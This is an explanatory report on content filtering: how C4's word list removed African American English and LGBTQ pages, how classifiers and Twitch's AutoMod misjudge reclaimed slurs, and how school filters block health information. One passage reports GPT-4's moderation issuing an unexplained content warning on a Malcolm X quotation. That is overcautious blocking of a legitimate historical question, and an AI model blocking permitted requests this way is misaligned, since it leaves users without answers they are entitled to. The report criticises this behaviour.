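The copy of C4 made without the word list has 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks). The finished C4 has 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens, so the list removed 7.6% of the pages but 21% of the text. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the pages that stayed. This is expected, because a single listed word is enough to remove a page and longer pages are more likely to contain one.

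### Removal rates by dialect

African American English (AAE) is a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans speak. It uses the habitual "be" for regular actions, so "He be driving" means that he drives regularly.

Web pages rarely state their authors' ethnicity, and Dodge and colleagues thought it ethically questionable to guess. They instead estimated each page's dialect with a statistical model published in 2016. Su Lin Blodgett, Lisa Green and Brendan O'Connor had trained the model on 60 million tweets with known locations, together with US census figures on race and ethnicity. It estimates the probability that a text belongs to each of four categories, which are AAE, Hispanic-aligned English, White-aligned English and a remaining category first meant for Asian-aligned English. Dodge and colleagues gave each page the most probable label.

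| Dialect label | Pages removed by the list | Share of C4 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The list removed AAE pages at nearly seven times the rate of White-aligned pages, and Hispanic-aligned pages at about five times the White-aligned rate. These figures are approximate. Together, the four rates imply that the list removed about 6.3% of all pages, less than the 7.6% implied by the page counts.

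A word list can't detect grammar, so nothing in "He be driving" would trigger it. The removals must come from other words on the same pages. For example, the list includes a reclaimed form of a racial slur, which Dodge and colleagues note is less offensive when used by a Black speaker than by a white one.

### Checking the dialect labels

A model trained on tweets may misclassify web pages. It could label a page of rap lyrics or pornography as AAE because the text shares some vocabulary with the tweets, regardless of who wrote the page.

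Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested the labels in *Data Caricatures*. They ran the same model on 12 corpora, including C4 with and without the word list. They then collected judgments on 1,054 C4 pages from three native speakers of AAE, which the paper calls African American Language. All three speakers had a background in linguistics.

Their counts are close to the original audit's. They found 447,032 AAE pages in the copy without the list and 280,604 in the finished C4, a removal rate of 37%.

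The model's dialect labels were often wrong. The readers found features of AAE on only 44.7% of the pages to which the model assigned an AAE probability between 0.5 and 0.6, and on 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the mislabelled pages were lists of search terms or of artists' names, such as Lil Wayne, and one was in Hawaiian Creole.

So more than half of the "AAE" pages that the native speakers checked may not be AAE at all. However, Deas and colleagues report that these readers recognised AAE more often on pages the list had removed than on pages it had kept. If that holds generally, the list removed genuine AAE at a higher rate than it removed the labelled pages as a whole, and the audit understated the problem rather than exaggerating it. This comparison depends on roughly 260 removed pages, about a quarter of the sample.

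Deas and colleagues used a program that detects 17 grammatical constructions typical of AAE, and every one was less frequent after the list was applied. The most common construction in the unfiltered copy, the missing "is" or "are" in sentences like "He at home", was far less common in the finished C4. The researchers suggest that the list may affect speakers differently by region and class, because speakers vary in which constructions they use.

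Song lyrics explain only a small part of the gap. Nearly 15% of the AAE pages in the unfiltered copy shared a run of eight tokens with a large collection of hip hop lyrics, compared with 12% in the finished C4. Excluding all those pages would lower the removal rate only from 37% to about 35%. The true effect is probably larger because the matching missed lyrics with altered spellings, but there would have to be many times more of them to account for the gap.

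Nobody has made a similar check of the Hispanic-aligned label in this work, so the 32% figure depends entirely on the tweet-trained model.

### How many of the removed pages were harmless?

The 42% includes pages that the engineers had good reason to remove, so it is not a false positive rate. Dodge and colleagues used a program to sort a random sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, holding 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care, but some of the nonsexual clusters consisted of hate speech.

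They also looked at 22 patterns for words that describe people, such as "christians", "women" and "gay". For each, they calculated its *pointwise mutual information* with removal, which shows whether two things occur together more often than chance would predict:

PMI = log [ P(mention and removal) / (P(mention) × P(removal)) ]

The value is zero if mentioning the group has no connection with removal, and positive if pages that mention it are removed unusually often. Words for sexual orientation scored highest, well above words for race and ethnicity. "Heterosexual" was among them, so part of the connection probably comes from pages about sex in general. But several of the removed pages were about same-sex marriage or dating. The list contains "sex", so the word "same-sex" alone may have triggered some of these removals.

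The researchers then read samples of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" and 50 that mentioned "gay". They judged 11 of the "lesbian" pages (22%) and 18 of the "gay" pages (36%) to be neither offensive nor sexual. Because the samples are small, new ones could easily give anything from about 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and 24% to 50% for "gay".

There is no such reading of the removed AAE pages in the audit, but a rough calculation shows how few of them would have to be harmless for the list to have a disparate effect. Out of every 100 AAE pages, the list removed 42 and kept 58. Let *f* be the harmless share of the removed pages, and suppose that all the kept pages were harmless. The false positive rate is then

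42*f* / (42*f* + 58)

If only one removed page in ten was harmless, the rate is 6.8%. Under the same assumption about kept pages, the rate for White-aligned English is at most 6.2%, and only if every White-aligned page the list removed was harmless.

One page in ten is a low threshold, and the judgments in *Data Caricatures* suggest that the list exceeded it. The native speakers also rated whether a language model could ever appropriately produce each text. They found 48.1% of the AAE texts inappropriate in the copy of C4 without the list and 28.9% in the finished C4. If the list removed about 37% of AAE pages, the speakers would have accepted roughly a fifth of what it removed. This estimate is loose because they often disagreed about what was appropriate. A disparate effect on AAE still looks likely, but its size is uncertain.

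By the same ratings, the text the list removed was worse on average than the text it kept, so the list partly worked.

### The AAE that stays in

The pages that the list did not remove were often poor examples of the dialect. The readers thought that 51% of the C4 texts with AAE features were unlikely to come from a native speaker, and 70% of those did not seem to be written by a human. Others came from companies imitating AAE on social media, such as one that invited customers to "Ball out by clicking the link below".

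This also limits what we can infer about people from the removal rates. A company's imitation of AAE counts as AAE, and a Black journalist's article in mainstream English will usually count as White-aligned. Dodge and colleagues measured only texts, so their discussion of "documents associated with Black and Hispanic authors" goes beyond what they measured.

The readers judged that 24.5% of the surviving AAE texts reinforced stereotypes about the dialect or its speakers. That figure deserves little weight, because the readers agreed with each other on this question no more often than expected by chance. Many of the texts they found inappropriate got through with listed words disguised, such as "fuk" or a swear word with asterisks in place of letters.

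Without the word list, AAE would still have made up only 0.11% of C4. In most of the corpora that Deas and colleagues studied, the dialect's share was between 0.007% and 0.18%, although about 10% of Americans speak it, by an estimate they cite. The share was lower still in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps mostly educational pages, and highest in RedPajama-v2, which applies relatively little filtering. The shortage is therefore mainly in the web text that developers start from, where everyday conversation is rare, and the word list made it worse.

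### Word lists in newer corpora

Some developers still use word lists, as in the German model by Gold and colleagues and the *FLUX* method for preparing web text, both from 2026. But many corpora now depend more on classifiers or on lists of web addresses. The adult-page filter for OSCAR, a multilingual corpus released in 2022, is based on the school address list described earlier. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* reports that the adult section of that list has about 3.7 million entries.

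Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models. They list only C4, Falcon and Google's Gemma under word lists and hand-written rules, and Qwen, Gemma and OLMo under classifiers. Google reported using "heuristics and model-based classifiers" for Gemma but didn't name them. Stranisci and Hardmeier found no method of filtering out harmful text in the reports on GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and several other models. Outsiders therefore can't tell from these reports whether some of the best-known models were trained on text filtered with a word list. The survey also found that developers had become less open over time. Google had released enough for others to rebuild C4 with and without its list, but most later developers published neither their filtering code nor its results.

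An old list can also affect a new corpus. Dolma, the corpus behind the OLMo models, uses a toxicity classifier, but it also includes C4. That part of Dolma therefore still reflects Shutterstock's choices, although some of the pages missing from C4 may have entered through other sources.

To see what different filters do to more recent text, Stranisci and Hardmeier took five samples of about 100,000 pages each from the August 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. They found an average of 128,025 mentions of named people per sample. Using public data, they sorted these people by gender and by whether they were Western or "post-colonial", a category that also includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. They then counted how many mentions each filter removed, which measures the effect on text about these groups rather than on text written in minority dialects.

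| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock's list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| A hate speech list, HateBase | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

These rates are much lower than C4's, partly because the researchers removed only the sentence with the listed word, not the whole page. Shutterstock's list removed mentions of women at nearly twice the rate of mentions of men. Pornography accounts for some of that gap, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed. Shutterstock's list removed fewer mentions of post-colonial people than of Western people of the same gender, but HateBase removed more.

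The terms that matched most often help explain the difference. For Shutterstock's list, they were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". Some of the matches for "dick" were probably the man's name. For HateBase, the most frequent matches included "slave" and "blacks", but also "married to" and "of white", which appear in ordinary sentences.

Quality filters, which keep pages that resemble a trusted source such as Wikipedia, removed far more text than either list. They removed between 11% and 45% of the mentions, depending on the group and the source. A developer who replaces a word list with such a filter may therefore lose more text than before.

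Deas and colleagues tested how 16 filters treat AAE. All 16 are trained models that developers use or have proposed for detecting language, toxicity or quality. The researchers ran each filter on equal numbers of AAE and White-aligned pages from RedPajama-v2 and compared the average scores. Thirteen were more likely to keep the White-aligned pages, and nine of the 16 differences were statistically significant.

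That result is weaker than it sounds because the researchers chose the AAE pages with the same dialect model. They took pages where the model was at least 80% sure, but their readers had found AAE on fewer than a third of such pages in C4. Some of what the filters rejected may therefore have been lists of search terms. In a separate test on material from known sources, 11 of the 16 filters favored transcripts of real AAE conversations over both tweets and hip hop lyrics. So the filters do not reject all AAE, but the kind they favor is scarce online.

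### Effects on the trained model

The list affected the vocabulary of T5, a language model that Google trained on C4. Language models read text in pieces from a fixed vocabulary, which developers build from sample text. Google built T5's vocabulary of 32,000 pieces from text that included the filtered English pages, so it has no pieces for the listed words. Dodge and colleagues point out that T5 has to read "sex" as "s" followed by "ex". T5 can still process the word, but only by combining pieces that mean other things.

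Dodge and colleagues also predicted that models trained on such text would perform poorly on text from and about minorities. The nearest test is in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), in which DeepMind researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 and measured its *loss* on tweets. Loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. The model's loss was 4.77 on White-aligned tweets and 5.53 on AAE tweets, which means it typically gave the next piece of an AAE tweet a little under half the probability it gave the next piece of a White-aligned one.

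Welbl and colleagues suggest that the shortage of AAE in C4 is the likely reason. The word list can explain only part of that shortage, since it reduced the dialect's share from 0.11% to 0.07%. Measuring its contribution would require training two otherwise identical models, one on C4 with the word list filter and one on C4 without it, and comparing them on AAE. Welbl and colleagues instead filtered the finished C4 further with a toxicity classifier called Perspective API. At the strictest setting, only 22% of the pages remained. A model trained on those pages was worse at predicting all kinds of text, and its loss rose more for AAE tweets than for White-aligned ones.

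The extra filtering also had benefits. When each model wrote 25 texts with no prompt, the probability that at least one was toxic fell from 16% to 4%. People who used AAE also got less toxic responses. When human raters scored continuations of AAE tweets from 0 to 1, average toxicity fell from 0.11 to 0.02, compared with 0.10 to 0.04 for White-aligned tweets. Each average comes from only 100 samples. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, likewise found that a model trained on filtered text was less likely to produce harmful text and lost only a little performance on standard tests. They also filtered without a word list, using a language model to estimate how likely certain harmful phrases were to follow each document and removing documents based on those estimates.

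Aggressive cleaning of this kind can make a model much worse at predicting text in minority dialects. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four methods to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They measured *perplexity*, the exponential of the loss, so higher perplexity means worse prediction. One method roughly doubled perplexity on harmless White-aligned tweets but more than quadrupled it on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English (AAE) as on White-aligned English. After another method was applied at its strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high.

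These figures show that a bias in the choice of "clean" text can carry over into the finished model. They do not measure the effect of a word list, because all four methods learned what to avoid from comments that people had labelled as toxic or harmless. The models in both studies are also very small by current standards, and a larger model trained on more text may perform better on a dialect that is rare in its training data.

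For most users, it matters more in practice that a model understands AAE than that it can write it. Deas and colleagues cite research in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English and trusted them more. But if a chatbot can't understand AAE, its speakers have to switch to another dialect to get a useful answer, as Xu and colleagues warn.

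## What happens to reclaimed slurs and words for identity?

A *reclaimed slur* is an insult that members of the group it targets use among themselves without hostility. Some Black Americans greet friends with a form of the n-word, and some gay men joke about themselves with an old slur for gay men. Both words are also common in abuse, and whether they are abusive depends on who says them to whom.

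### Speaker and audience

*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) studies slurs on social media using the philosopher Robin Jeshion's distinction between two kinds of reclamation. In *pride* reclamation, a group turns the insult into an acceptable name for itself, as happened with "queer". In *insular* reclamation, the word expresses camaraderie inside the group but stays unacceptable as a name for it, as with the n-word. When a friendly greeting uses a word of this second kind, an outsider who repeats it word for word may be insulting the person they greet.

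The audience matters too, because members of a group don't all accept the same words. *Using LLMs to Moderate Content* (Boicel, 2024) gives the example of The Slants, an Asian American rock band that won a US Supreme Court case over registering its name, a slur, as a trademark. Many Asian American organisations disagreed with the ruling. Chance and colleagues interviewed a trans person who did not use the slur for gay men because they thought it belonged to gay men who are not trans. People can also use a slur to demean another member of their own group.

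Another interviewee said the n-word signals malice more strongly when it ends in "-er" than in "-a". A list-maker who knows this can treat the two spellings differently, but the list still has no information about who is writing or to whom.

Word lists also block harmless messages that use a neutral name for a group, such as "lesbian", or quote a slur to report or oppose abuse. Mistakes with neutral names are the easiest to fix, because a list-maker can delete "lesbian" and still block slurs against lesbians. Deleting a slur would let through attacks along with the friendly uses and quotations.

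### Neutral names on word lists

Ten of the twelve word lists that Ramesh and colleagues compared contained at least one of their 87 neutral words for gender and sexual minorities. The words they found included "gay", "lesbian", "trans" and "queer". "Gay" and "queer" appeared more often across the lists than "whores".

The table shows five of the lists, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

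| List | Neutral words (of 87) | Insulting words (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | 14 | 13 |
| Wiktionary's derogatory terms | 3 | 15 |
| HateBase | 2 | 8 |
| Surge AI | 1 | 14 |
| Shutterstock | 0 | 5 |

The list from Surge AI, a data company, includes one more of the insulting words than Carnegie Mellon's list does, but only one neutral word. This shows that a list can cover slurs well without including the neutral words for the groups they target.

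A neutral name for a group can be useful on a list that helps researchers find posts about that group, but it causes trouble when somebody reuses the list to block posts. Ramesh and colleagues describe a project that compiled a list of words inappropriate for children from two older lists. The compilers debated at length whether to include "gay" and "queer", and kept them because both older lists had them.

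Removing the neutral names from a blocklist does not always solve the problem. Shutterstock's list has none of the 87, but filtering C4 with it removed harmless pages about gay people and lesbians.

Neutral words for identity can also cause trouble in live services. One of Chance and colleagues' interviewees said they had lost a Facebook Marketplace account because their profile contained the word "trans". This is one person's report, and Facebook has not disclosed its method, so the cause could have been a list, a classifier or something else.

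### Slurs in quotation

In September 2023, Boicel gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a line containing the n-word from a speech by the civil rights leader Malcolm X. The system returned a content warning with no explanation and no information about the author. When she uploaded a screenshot of the same words, it explained them. Boicel attributes the warning to OpenAI's moderation tool, which sorts text into categories such as hate. Her test was informal and the product has changed since, but it shows how a filter can block a question about history that the model can answer.

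Such cases are difficult for human reviewers too. Meta removed an Instagram post that showed Arabic slurs for gay men, although the person who posted it was Arab and did not intend to incite hatred. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions, overturned the removal. According to Boicel, the debate over the post lasted a year.

### The same sentence from two speakers

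In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues tested how much the speaker's identity changes people's judgment of a text. They started with 3 million tweets by about 3,000 people who listed non-binary pronouns in their Twitter profiles. From these they picked tweets that seemed to use a slur harmlessly but that the Detoxify classifier had scored as highly toxic. They replaced each slur with a blank to make 109 templates, then filled the blanks with eight words. They named the result QueerReclaimLex.

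One of the eight words was "queer", which Ramesh and colleagues had counted as neutral. Both choices are defensible, since the word began as an insult and many people now use it as an ordinary name.

Two of six transgender or non-binary annotators judged each sentence, first assuming that its author belonged to the group the word refers to, and then that the author was an outsider. They labelled 15.5% of the sentences harmful if a member wrote them and 82.4% if an outsider did.

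The instructions probably account for some of this gap, because nine of the eleven kinds of harm they listed, including using a slur as an insult, counted only if an outsider wrote the text. The researchers also dropped 88 cases in which one annotator saw clear harm and the other saw none. The figures therefore show how people apply a rule that already treats members more leniently, and are weaker evidence of what they would decide without it.

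The purpose of a sentence also mattered. The annotators were less likely to object to an outsider who was quoting someone, recalling an incident, answering abuse or discussing the slur itself. When they objected to a member's sentence, it was mostly because the member applied the slur to somebody else. They never labelled a member's recollection harmful. In one recollection template, the author describes a stranger calling them the slur that day.

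Dorn and colleagues then ran the sentences through five systems, none of which was a word list. Detoxify and Perspective API are classifiers, and GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral are language models that the researchers instructed to score each text for harm.

The most telling results come from 464 texts whose wording, such as "some of us", showed that the author belonged to the group. When the systems received no other information about the author, between 92% and 96% of their flags on these texts were wrong. That share is so high partly because the published figures imply that only about 15 of the texts were harmful. On that basis, Perspective wrongly flagged roughly 18% of the harmless texts, Detoxify 48% and GPT-3.5 59%.

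Detoxify's result is partly due to the study's design, because the researchers had chosen tweets that it already scored as toxic. The same problem affects a later comparison in *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang. *SLAyiNG* reports that Detoxify did better on its examples than on QueerReclaimLex, and takes this as confirmation that reclaimed slurs cause more errors. Reclaimed slurs may well cause more errors, but Detoxify would have done worse on QueerReclaimLex anyway because of how the tweets were chosen.

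Cohen (2024), in *Flagged for Being Queer*, an article from the researchers' university, reports that the study's models were in some cases "right less than 24% of the time". This is misleading because the 24% is an F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful texts that a system catches. It does not count harmless texts that the system correctly leaves alone. Mistral, when given extra instructions, had the highest F1 score on the 464 texts, at 24%, and it judged more than nine in ten of them correctly in that test.

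In the study, the choice of slur also explained at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' judgments, but at least 19% in the language models' scores when the models had no information about the author. So even systems that read the whole sentence were reacting partly to the word itself, which is all a blocklist checks. They relied on it less when the researchers told them who the author was and gave them worked examples.

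### Drag performers and white nationalists

An earlier and better-known study, *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021), also used Perspective, the classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. It scored tweets by prominent drag queens. According to Dorn and colleagues, Perspective rated tweets by contestants on the television show *RuPaul's Drag Race* as more toxic than tweets by white nationalists.

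The likely reason is what linguists call *mock impoliteness*. LGBTQ people sometimes trade playful insults, which helps them cope with real hostility, and a classifier that reacts to rude words will give these exchanges high scores. A white nationalist who argues politely for excluding a minority uses far fewer of those words. Perspective only produced scores, and each deployer chose the score at which to remove a comment. The comparison therefore shows which tweets were at greater risk of removal, but not how many were removed.

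Chance and colleagues examined Perspective again with 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs. They asked members of the targeted groups whether they would want a moderation system to report each post as hate speech, first if a member had written it and then if an outsider had. They compared the share who said yes with Perspective's score for an attack on identity, which also runs from 0 to 1. For the n-word, the two differed by 0.14 on average when the annotators imagined an outsider, and by 0.42 when they imagined a Black author. Perspective gave every post with the n-word a score of at least 0.40, in effect scoring them all as if outsiders had written them.

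Only six people annotated the posts containing the n-word, so these averages are rough. Perspective is also being discontinued. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight possible replacements on the same posts, and none reliably matched the annotators' judgments.

### The audit of Twitch's AutoMod

The streaming site Twitch has a chat filter called AutoMod, which is a different product from Discord's filter of the same name. It holds suspicious messages until a moderator allows or rejects them. Twitch says AutoMod uses machine learning but has disclosed little about how it works. The people who run a channel can also write their own blocklist.

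In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) studied Twitch because they could test its filter, AutoMod, without exposing anyone else to abuse. They set up channels that only they could see. One program sent messages to the chat, a second recorded the messages that appeared, and a third recorded the messages that AutoMod held and the reason listed for each. They sent more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets of hateful and harmless text, with the discrimination filters at their strictest setting.

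| Collection | Hateful messages missed | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC, social media posts | 81% | 9% |
| DynaHate, written to fool hate classifiers | 59% | 41% |
| ToxiGen, machine-written hate without open insults | 93% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus, veiled hate from Twitter | 94% | 3% |
| All four | 78% | 16% |

On DynaHate, AutoMod blocked 41% of the hateful messages and 41% of the harmless ones, which is no better than blocking messages at random. DynaHate is an especially hard test, but AutoMod also missed four-fifths of the SBIC posts that every annotator had found offensive.

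To find out what AutoMod was reacting to, the researchers took 110 hateful SBIC messages that contained no slurs and that AutoMod had let through. They replaced the name of the group in each message with a slur for that group, and AutoMod then blocked all 110.

The researchers also tested harmless uses of sensitive words, because Twitch's rules allow some otherwise forbidden terms "in an empowering way or as terms of endearment". They chose 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs and had GPT-4o, a language model, write educational or affirming sentences with them. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at its medium setting and 98.5% at its maximum. During the audit, it held the message "All LGBTQ people should live freely", with the reason listed as "Sexuality, sex, or gender".

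The 89.5% shows that when AutoMod reacts to a phrase, putting it in a friendly or educational sentence rarely prevents a block. These percentages don't mean that AutoMod blocks nine in ten harmless messages about minorities, because the researchers picked the phrases by hand for being sensitive and a model wrote the sentences. Some of the sentences also contained a swear word or the name of a terrorist group, which other filters might block too. The 16% for all four collections is a better guide to harmless text in general, although it depends heavily on DynaHate.

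Earlier messages in the chat made no difference either. AutoMod blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages when the researchers sent them alone, and the same 35 when they mixed in 100 harmless ones. AutoMod would presumably be no more lenient with friends who have been joking all evening than with a stranger who has just arrived.

Some messages never appeared in the chat, and AutoMod never reported holding them. Most contained specific slurs, and two spellings of the n-word accounted for nearly 800 of the occurrences. Shukla and colleagues infer that Twitch runs a hidden word list before messages reach AutoMod. Twitch does not document this step, but the pattern fits a list well.

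If they are right, the hidden list protects some groups more than others. With AutoMod's filter for race and religion turned off, this early step accounted for 37.4% of the hate against Black people that Twitch caught in two of the collections, compared with 8.6% for hate against Muslims and 6.1% for hate against Jews. But the list would also stop a Black viewer's friendly use of the n-word on a Black streamer's channel. The message would never reach the queue where a moderator could approve it, so the streamer might never know anyone had sent it.

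### The case for strict lists

People who face abuse often want slurs blocked without exceptions, and they have good reasons. A slur in a live chat reaches its target immediately, while a friend whose joke is blocked can usually say something else. A filter usually can't identify the speaker, and if it made exceptions for members of a group, abusers could claim to be members.

Telling a filter to allow reclaimed words can also make it more lenient with hostile uses. Chance and Chang tested this with ShieldGemma, a Google model that estimates the probability that a text breaks a written policy. When they added an instruction that reclaimed language was not a violation, the average probability fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses but also by 0.06 for hostile ones, and the model got no better at telling the two apart.

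Asking the group concerned doesn't produce a clear rule either. Chance and colleagues asked their annotators to label each slur as pride reclamation, insular reclamation or neither. All the annotators agreed on only 3% to 7% of the posts, and the label they agreed on was almost always "neither". One interviewee wondered whether sparing one person from harm would justify harming the people who use the word themselves, and said, "I don't know what a better world would be like."

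Dorn and colleagues' annotators agreed much more often, on 83% of judgments about members' sentences. They had a detailed definition of harm to apply, whereas Chance and colleagues gave no training and asked for personal views, which makes the difference less surprising. A written rule can make people's answers more consistent, but somebody has to choose the rule, and members of the group may not accept it.

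A filter could try to work out who is speaking. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, built a system that does this for slurs against LGBTQ people. A language model first estimates from a tweet and its author's profile how likely the author is to be LGBTQ. The system then trains a second model on those estimates and combines what that model learns with a hate speech classifier. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities because it supports surveillance. A service that made these predictions would hold guesses about its users' sexuality, including users who have told nobody. Those users would also be the hardest to identify, so the system would probably keep blocking them.

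Without such guesses, the right setting depends on who uses the service. Suppose a filter blocks every sentence in QueerReclaimLex, and a block counts as wrongful if the annotators did not label the sentence harmful. Then 24% of the blocks are wrongful if members of the group write a tenth of the sentences, 51% if they write half, and 78% if they write nine-tenths. The figures would be different in real conversations, because Dorn and colleagues selected sentences that looked harmless. But most of a strict list's blocks are likely to be right in a public gaming chat and wrong in a support group for trans people.

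Strict lists also stop fewer abusers than their supporters might hope. Shukla and colleagues disguised 50 phrases that AutoMod always blocked. AutoMod caught 42% when they changed the spelling but kept the sound, 22% when they put a space inside the word, and 4% when they replaced letters with asterisks. It did better with the most notorious slurs, and recognised the n-word in every disguise except when it was spelled backwards. According to Chance and colleagues, people in the targeted groups already use asterisks and altered spellings to keep filters from removing their posts. Abusers can use the same tricks, so a strict list most reliably blocks people who write the word normally because they don't expect anyone to object.

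If a vendor supplies one fixed list to both the gaming chat and the support group, the list will be wrong for at least one of them. The people who run the support group know who their members are and could exempt the words those members use, but only if the product allows exceptions, as Discord's does.

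## What happens to health information?

Health information is hard to write without words that filters flag. A page on contraception has to mention sex, a leaflet on testicular cancer has to name the testicles, and a psychiatrist has to record whether a patient has thought about suicide. Someone joking with friends can often pick another word, but a medical term rarely has a substitute that patients would recognise and doctors would accept.

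School web filters block pages that someone is trying to open, unlike the word list that removed medical pages from C4. In the United States, journalists and campaigners have obtained logs of what school filters block.

### What US law requires

The US Congress passed the Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA) in 2000. It applies to schools and libraries that accept federal discounts on internet access, and it is the main reason nearly all US schools have a web filter.

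The law's blocking requirement covers "pictures" that are obscene, are child pornography or are harmful to minors, as quoted in *GoGuardian* (Maass, Barnett and Kelley, 2023), a study for the digital rights group EFF. A page of text about contraception contains no such pictures, so this requirement gives a school no reason to block it.

A school that filters too little can lose its discounts, but the law sets no penalty for filtering too much, according to *Schools Were Just Supposed To Block Porn* (2024) by The Markup, a US news outlet that investigates technology. Schools therefore have an incentive to block too much, much like the makers of word lists, who hear more about what they miss than about what they wrongly block.

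The American Library Association challenged the law, and in 2003 the Supreme Court upheld it by six votes to three, partly because library users aged 17 and over could ask for a site to be unblocked. School students often don't have that option. In ten of the 16 school districts that gave The Markup records, students had no way to appeal against a block. Three more accepted requests only through a teacher, and three let students appeal directly.

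### Blocked searches in Albuquerque

The most detailed logs come from Albuquerque Public Schools in New Mexico, which gave the magazine WIRED its records from January 2022 to August 2023. WIRED's *Inside America’s School Internet Censorship Machine* (2023) reports that the district's filter, made by GoGuardian, blocked an eighth-grader's search for "suicide prevention", a third-grader's search for "latina" and a sixth-grader's search for "black man". The filter also stopped a twelfth-grader from reading a Stanford Medicine article on handgun ownership and the risk of suicide.

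WIRED corrected its count of records from more than 117 million to nearly 13.6 million, but the original figure still appears on sites that quoted the first version. About four-fifths of the 13.6 million records come from less than three months in the summer of 2023, when the district tried a filter from another company, Blocksi. GoGuardian had blocked an average of 4,335 requests a day, and Blocksi blocked more than 137,000. A change in student behavior is unlikely to explain a 30-fold increase, so most of it must come from the product and the way the district set it up.

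The logs show that the filters blocked ordinary health searches, but they can't be used to calculate a false positive rate. The article doesn't report how many requests got through, and nobody sorted the blocked requests into harmful and harmless. Many of the blocked requests were for games, advertisements and spam.

### Words, categories and settings

A filter can block a health page without matching any word on it, and in Albuquerque at least three things could cause a block.

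The first was the district's own list. District staff had added the keyword "assault" in Blocksi, which blocked news articles at least 90 times. Blocksi's chief executive told WIRED that the company "would not recommend" that entry. More than 57% of Blocksi's blocks in Albuquerque matched a keyword or web address that a district employee had added. The district could read and edit those entries, so most of Blocksi's blocks there did not come from a vendor's hidden list.

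Vendors also sort websites into categories, which a district can block or allow. Blocksi has 79 categories, including "abortion" and "sex education". In Albuquerque, the "abortion" category blocked the homepage of Planned Parenthood, a provider of reproductive health care, and "health and wellness" blocked medical information on reproductive hormones. The district had chosen to block these categories, but Blocksi had decided which sites belonged in them. The Markup found that vendors treat the full contents of a category as proprietary. A district can therefore block a category without knowing every site in it.

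Finally, a trained model may classify the page. GoGuardian says it uses machine learning to assess a page's content and context, not just its keywords. But its filter blocked a tenth-grader's one-word search for "gay". The district's technology director said the word should not have been blocked on its own. When she searched for it herself, Google's results included a map of local gay bars, so she suspected that the district's ban on alcohol-related content had triggered the block. If she was right, the search would still have been blocked even if "gay" had been removed from every list.

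The cause of the "suicide prevention" block is just as uncertain. GoGuardian says it does not block searches by default, but teachers can add restrictions for a class, and parents can add their own outside school hours. The student saw only a message from the district that an administrator had blocked the site.

Another GoGuardian feature does match words, and alerts staff to a page without blocking it. Maass and colleagues obtained records of these alerts from schools in several states. In one Texas district, the word "colon" triggered more than 900 alerts in February and March 2023. The flagged pages included anatomy lessons, punctuation guides and biographies of Christopher Columbus, whose Spanish surname is Colón. Elsewhere, pages on the benefits of sexual abstinence triggered alerts for containing "penis" and "vagina", and therapy sites triggered them for discussing suicidal thoughts.

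This feature also scans a page's source code, including text visitors never see. An Epilepsy Foundation article about service animals triggered an alert for "cannabis" and "rectal", which appeared only in the headlines of other articles stored in the code. An article explaining the difference between "transgender" and "transsexual" triggered an alert partly because of a Viagra advertisement. Health sites are especially prone to this mistake because a harmless page often links to articles on more sensitive conditions.

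GoGuardian told EFF that it had removed all LGBTQ terms from its keyword list after a review in late 2022. In the 2023 records, an article about diagnosing gender dysphoria still triggered an alert, for the words "penis", "vagina", "sex" and "sexual". A vendor can remove a group's name from its list and still flag that group's medical information because it names body parts.

Maass and colleagues judged most of the flagged sites unobjectionable, but they did not publish a count of harmless and harmful ones, and EFF campaigns against this kind of monitoring. Their individual examples are easier to rely on because each record includes the matched word and often the page. Alerts can also do harm by revealing health information. From one set of records, the researchers could work out that a particular student had irritable bowel syndrome.

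### Sixteen districts compared

The Markup's study covers more places than WIRED's but in less detail. Its reporters asked 26 districts for lists of the websites their filters had blocked in the past month, and 16 districts in 11 states supplied records. According to The Markup's *How We Investigated Web Censorship in Schools*, they began with the 15 districts that had banned the most library books, so the sample does not represent the country.

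Thirteen of the districts disclosed the category behind each block. Eight had blocked sites labelled "sex education" or "abortion", and nine had blocked sites labelled "health" or "health sites". Only one of the 13 had done neither. These counts probably overstate the effect on students, because the records don't show who was trying to open a page. When The Markup asked about sites including cdc.gov, which belongs to the US public health agency, technology staff in two districts said their filters blocked certain legitimate sites only for guests on the school network.

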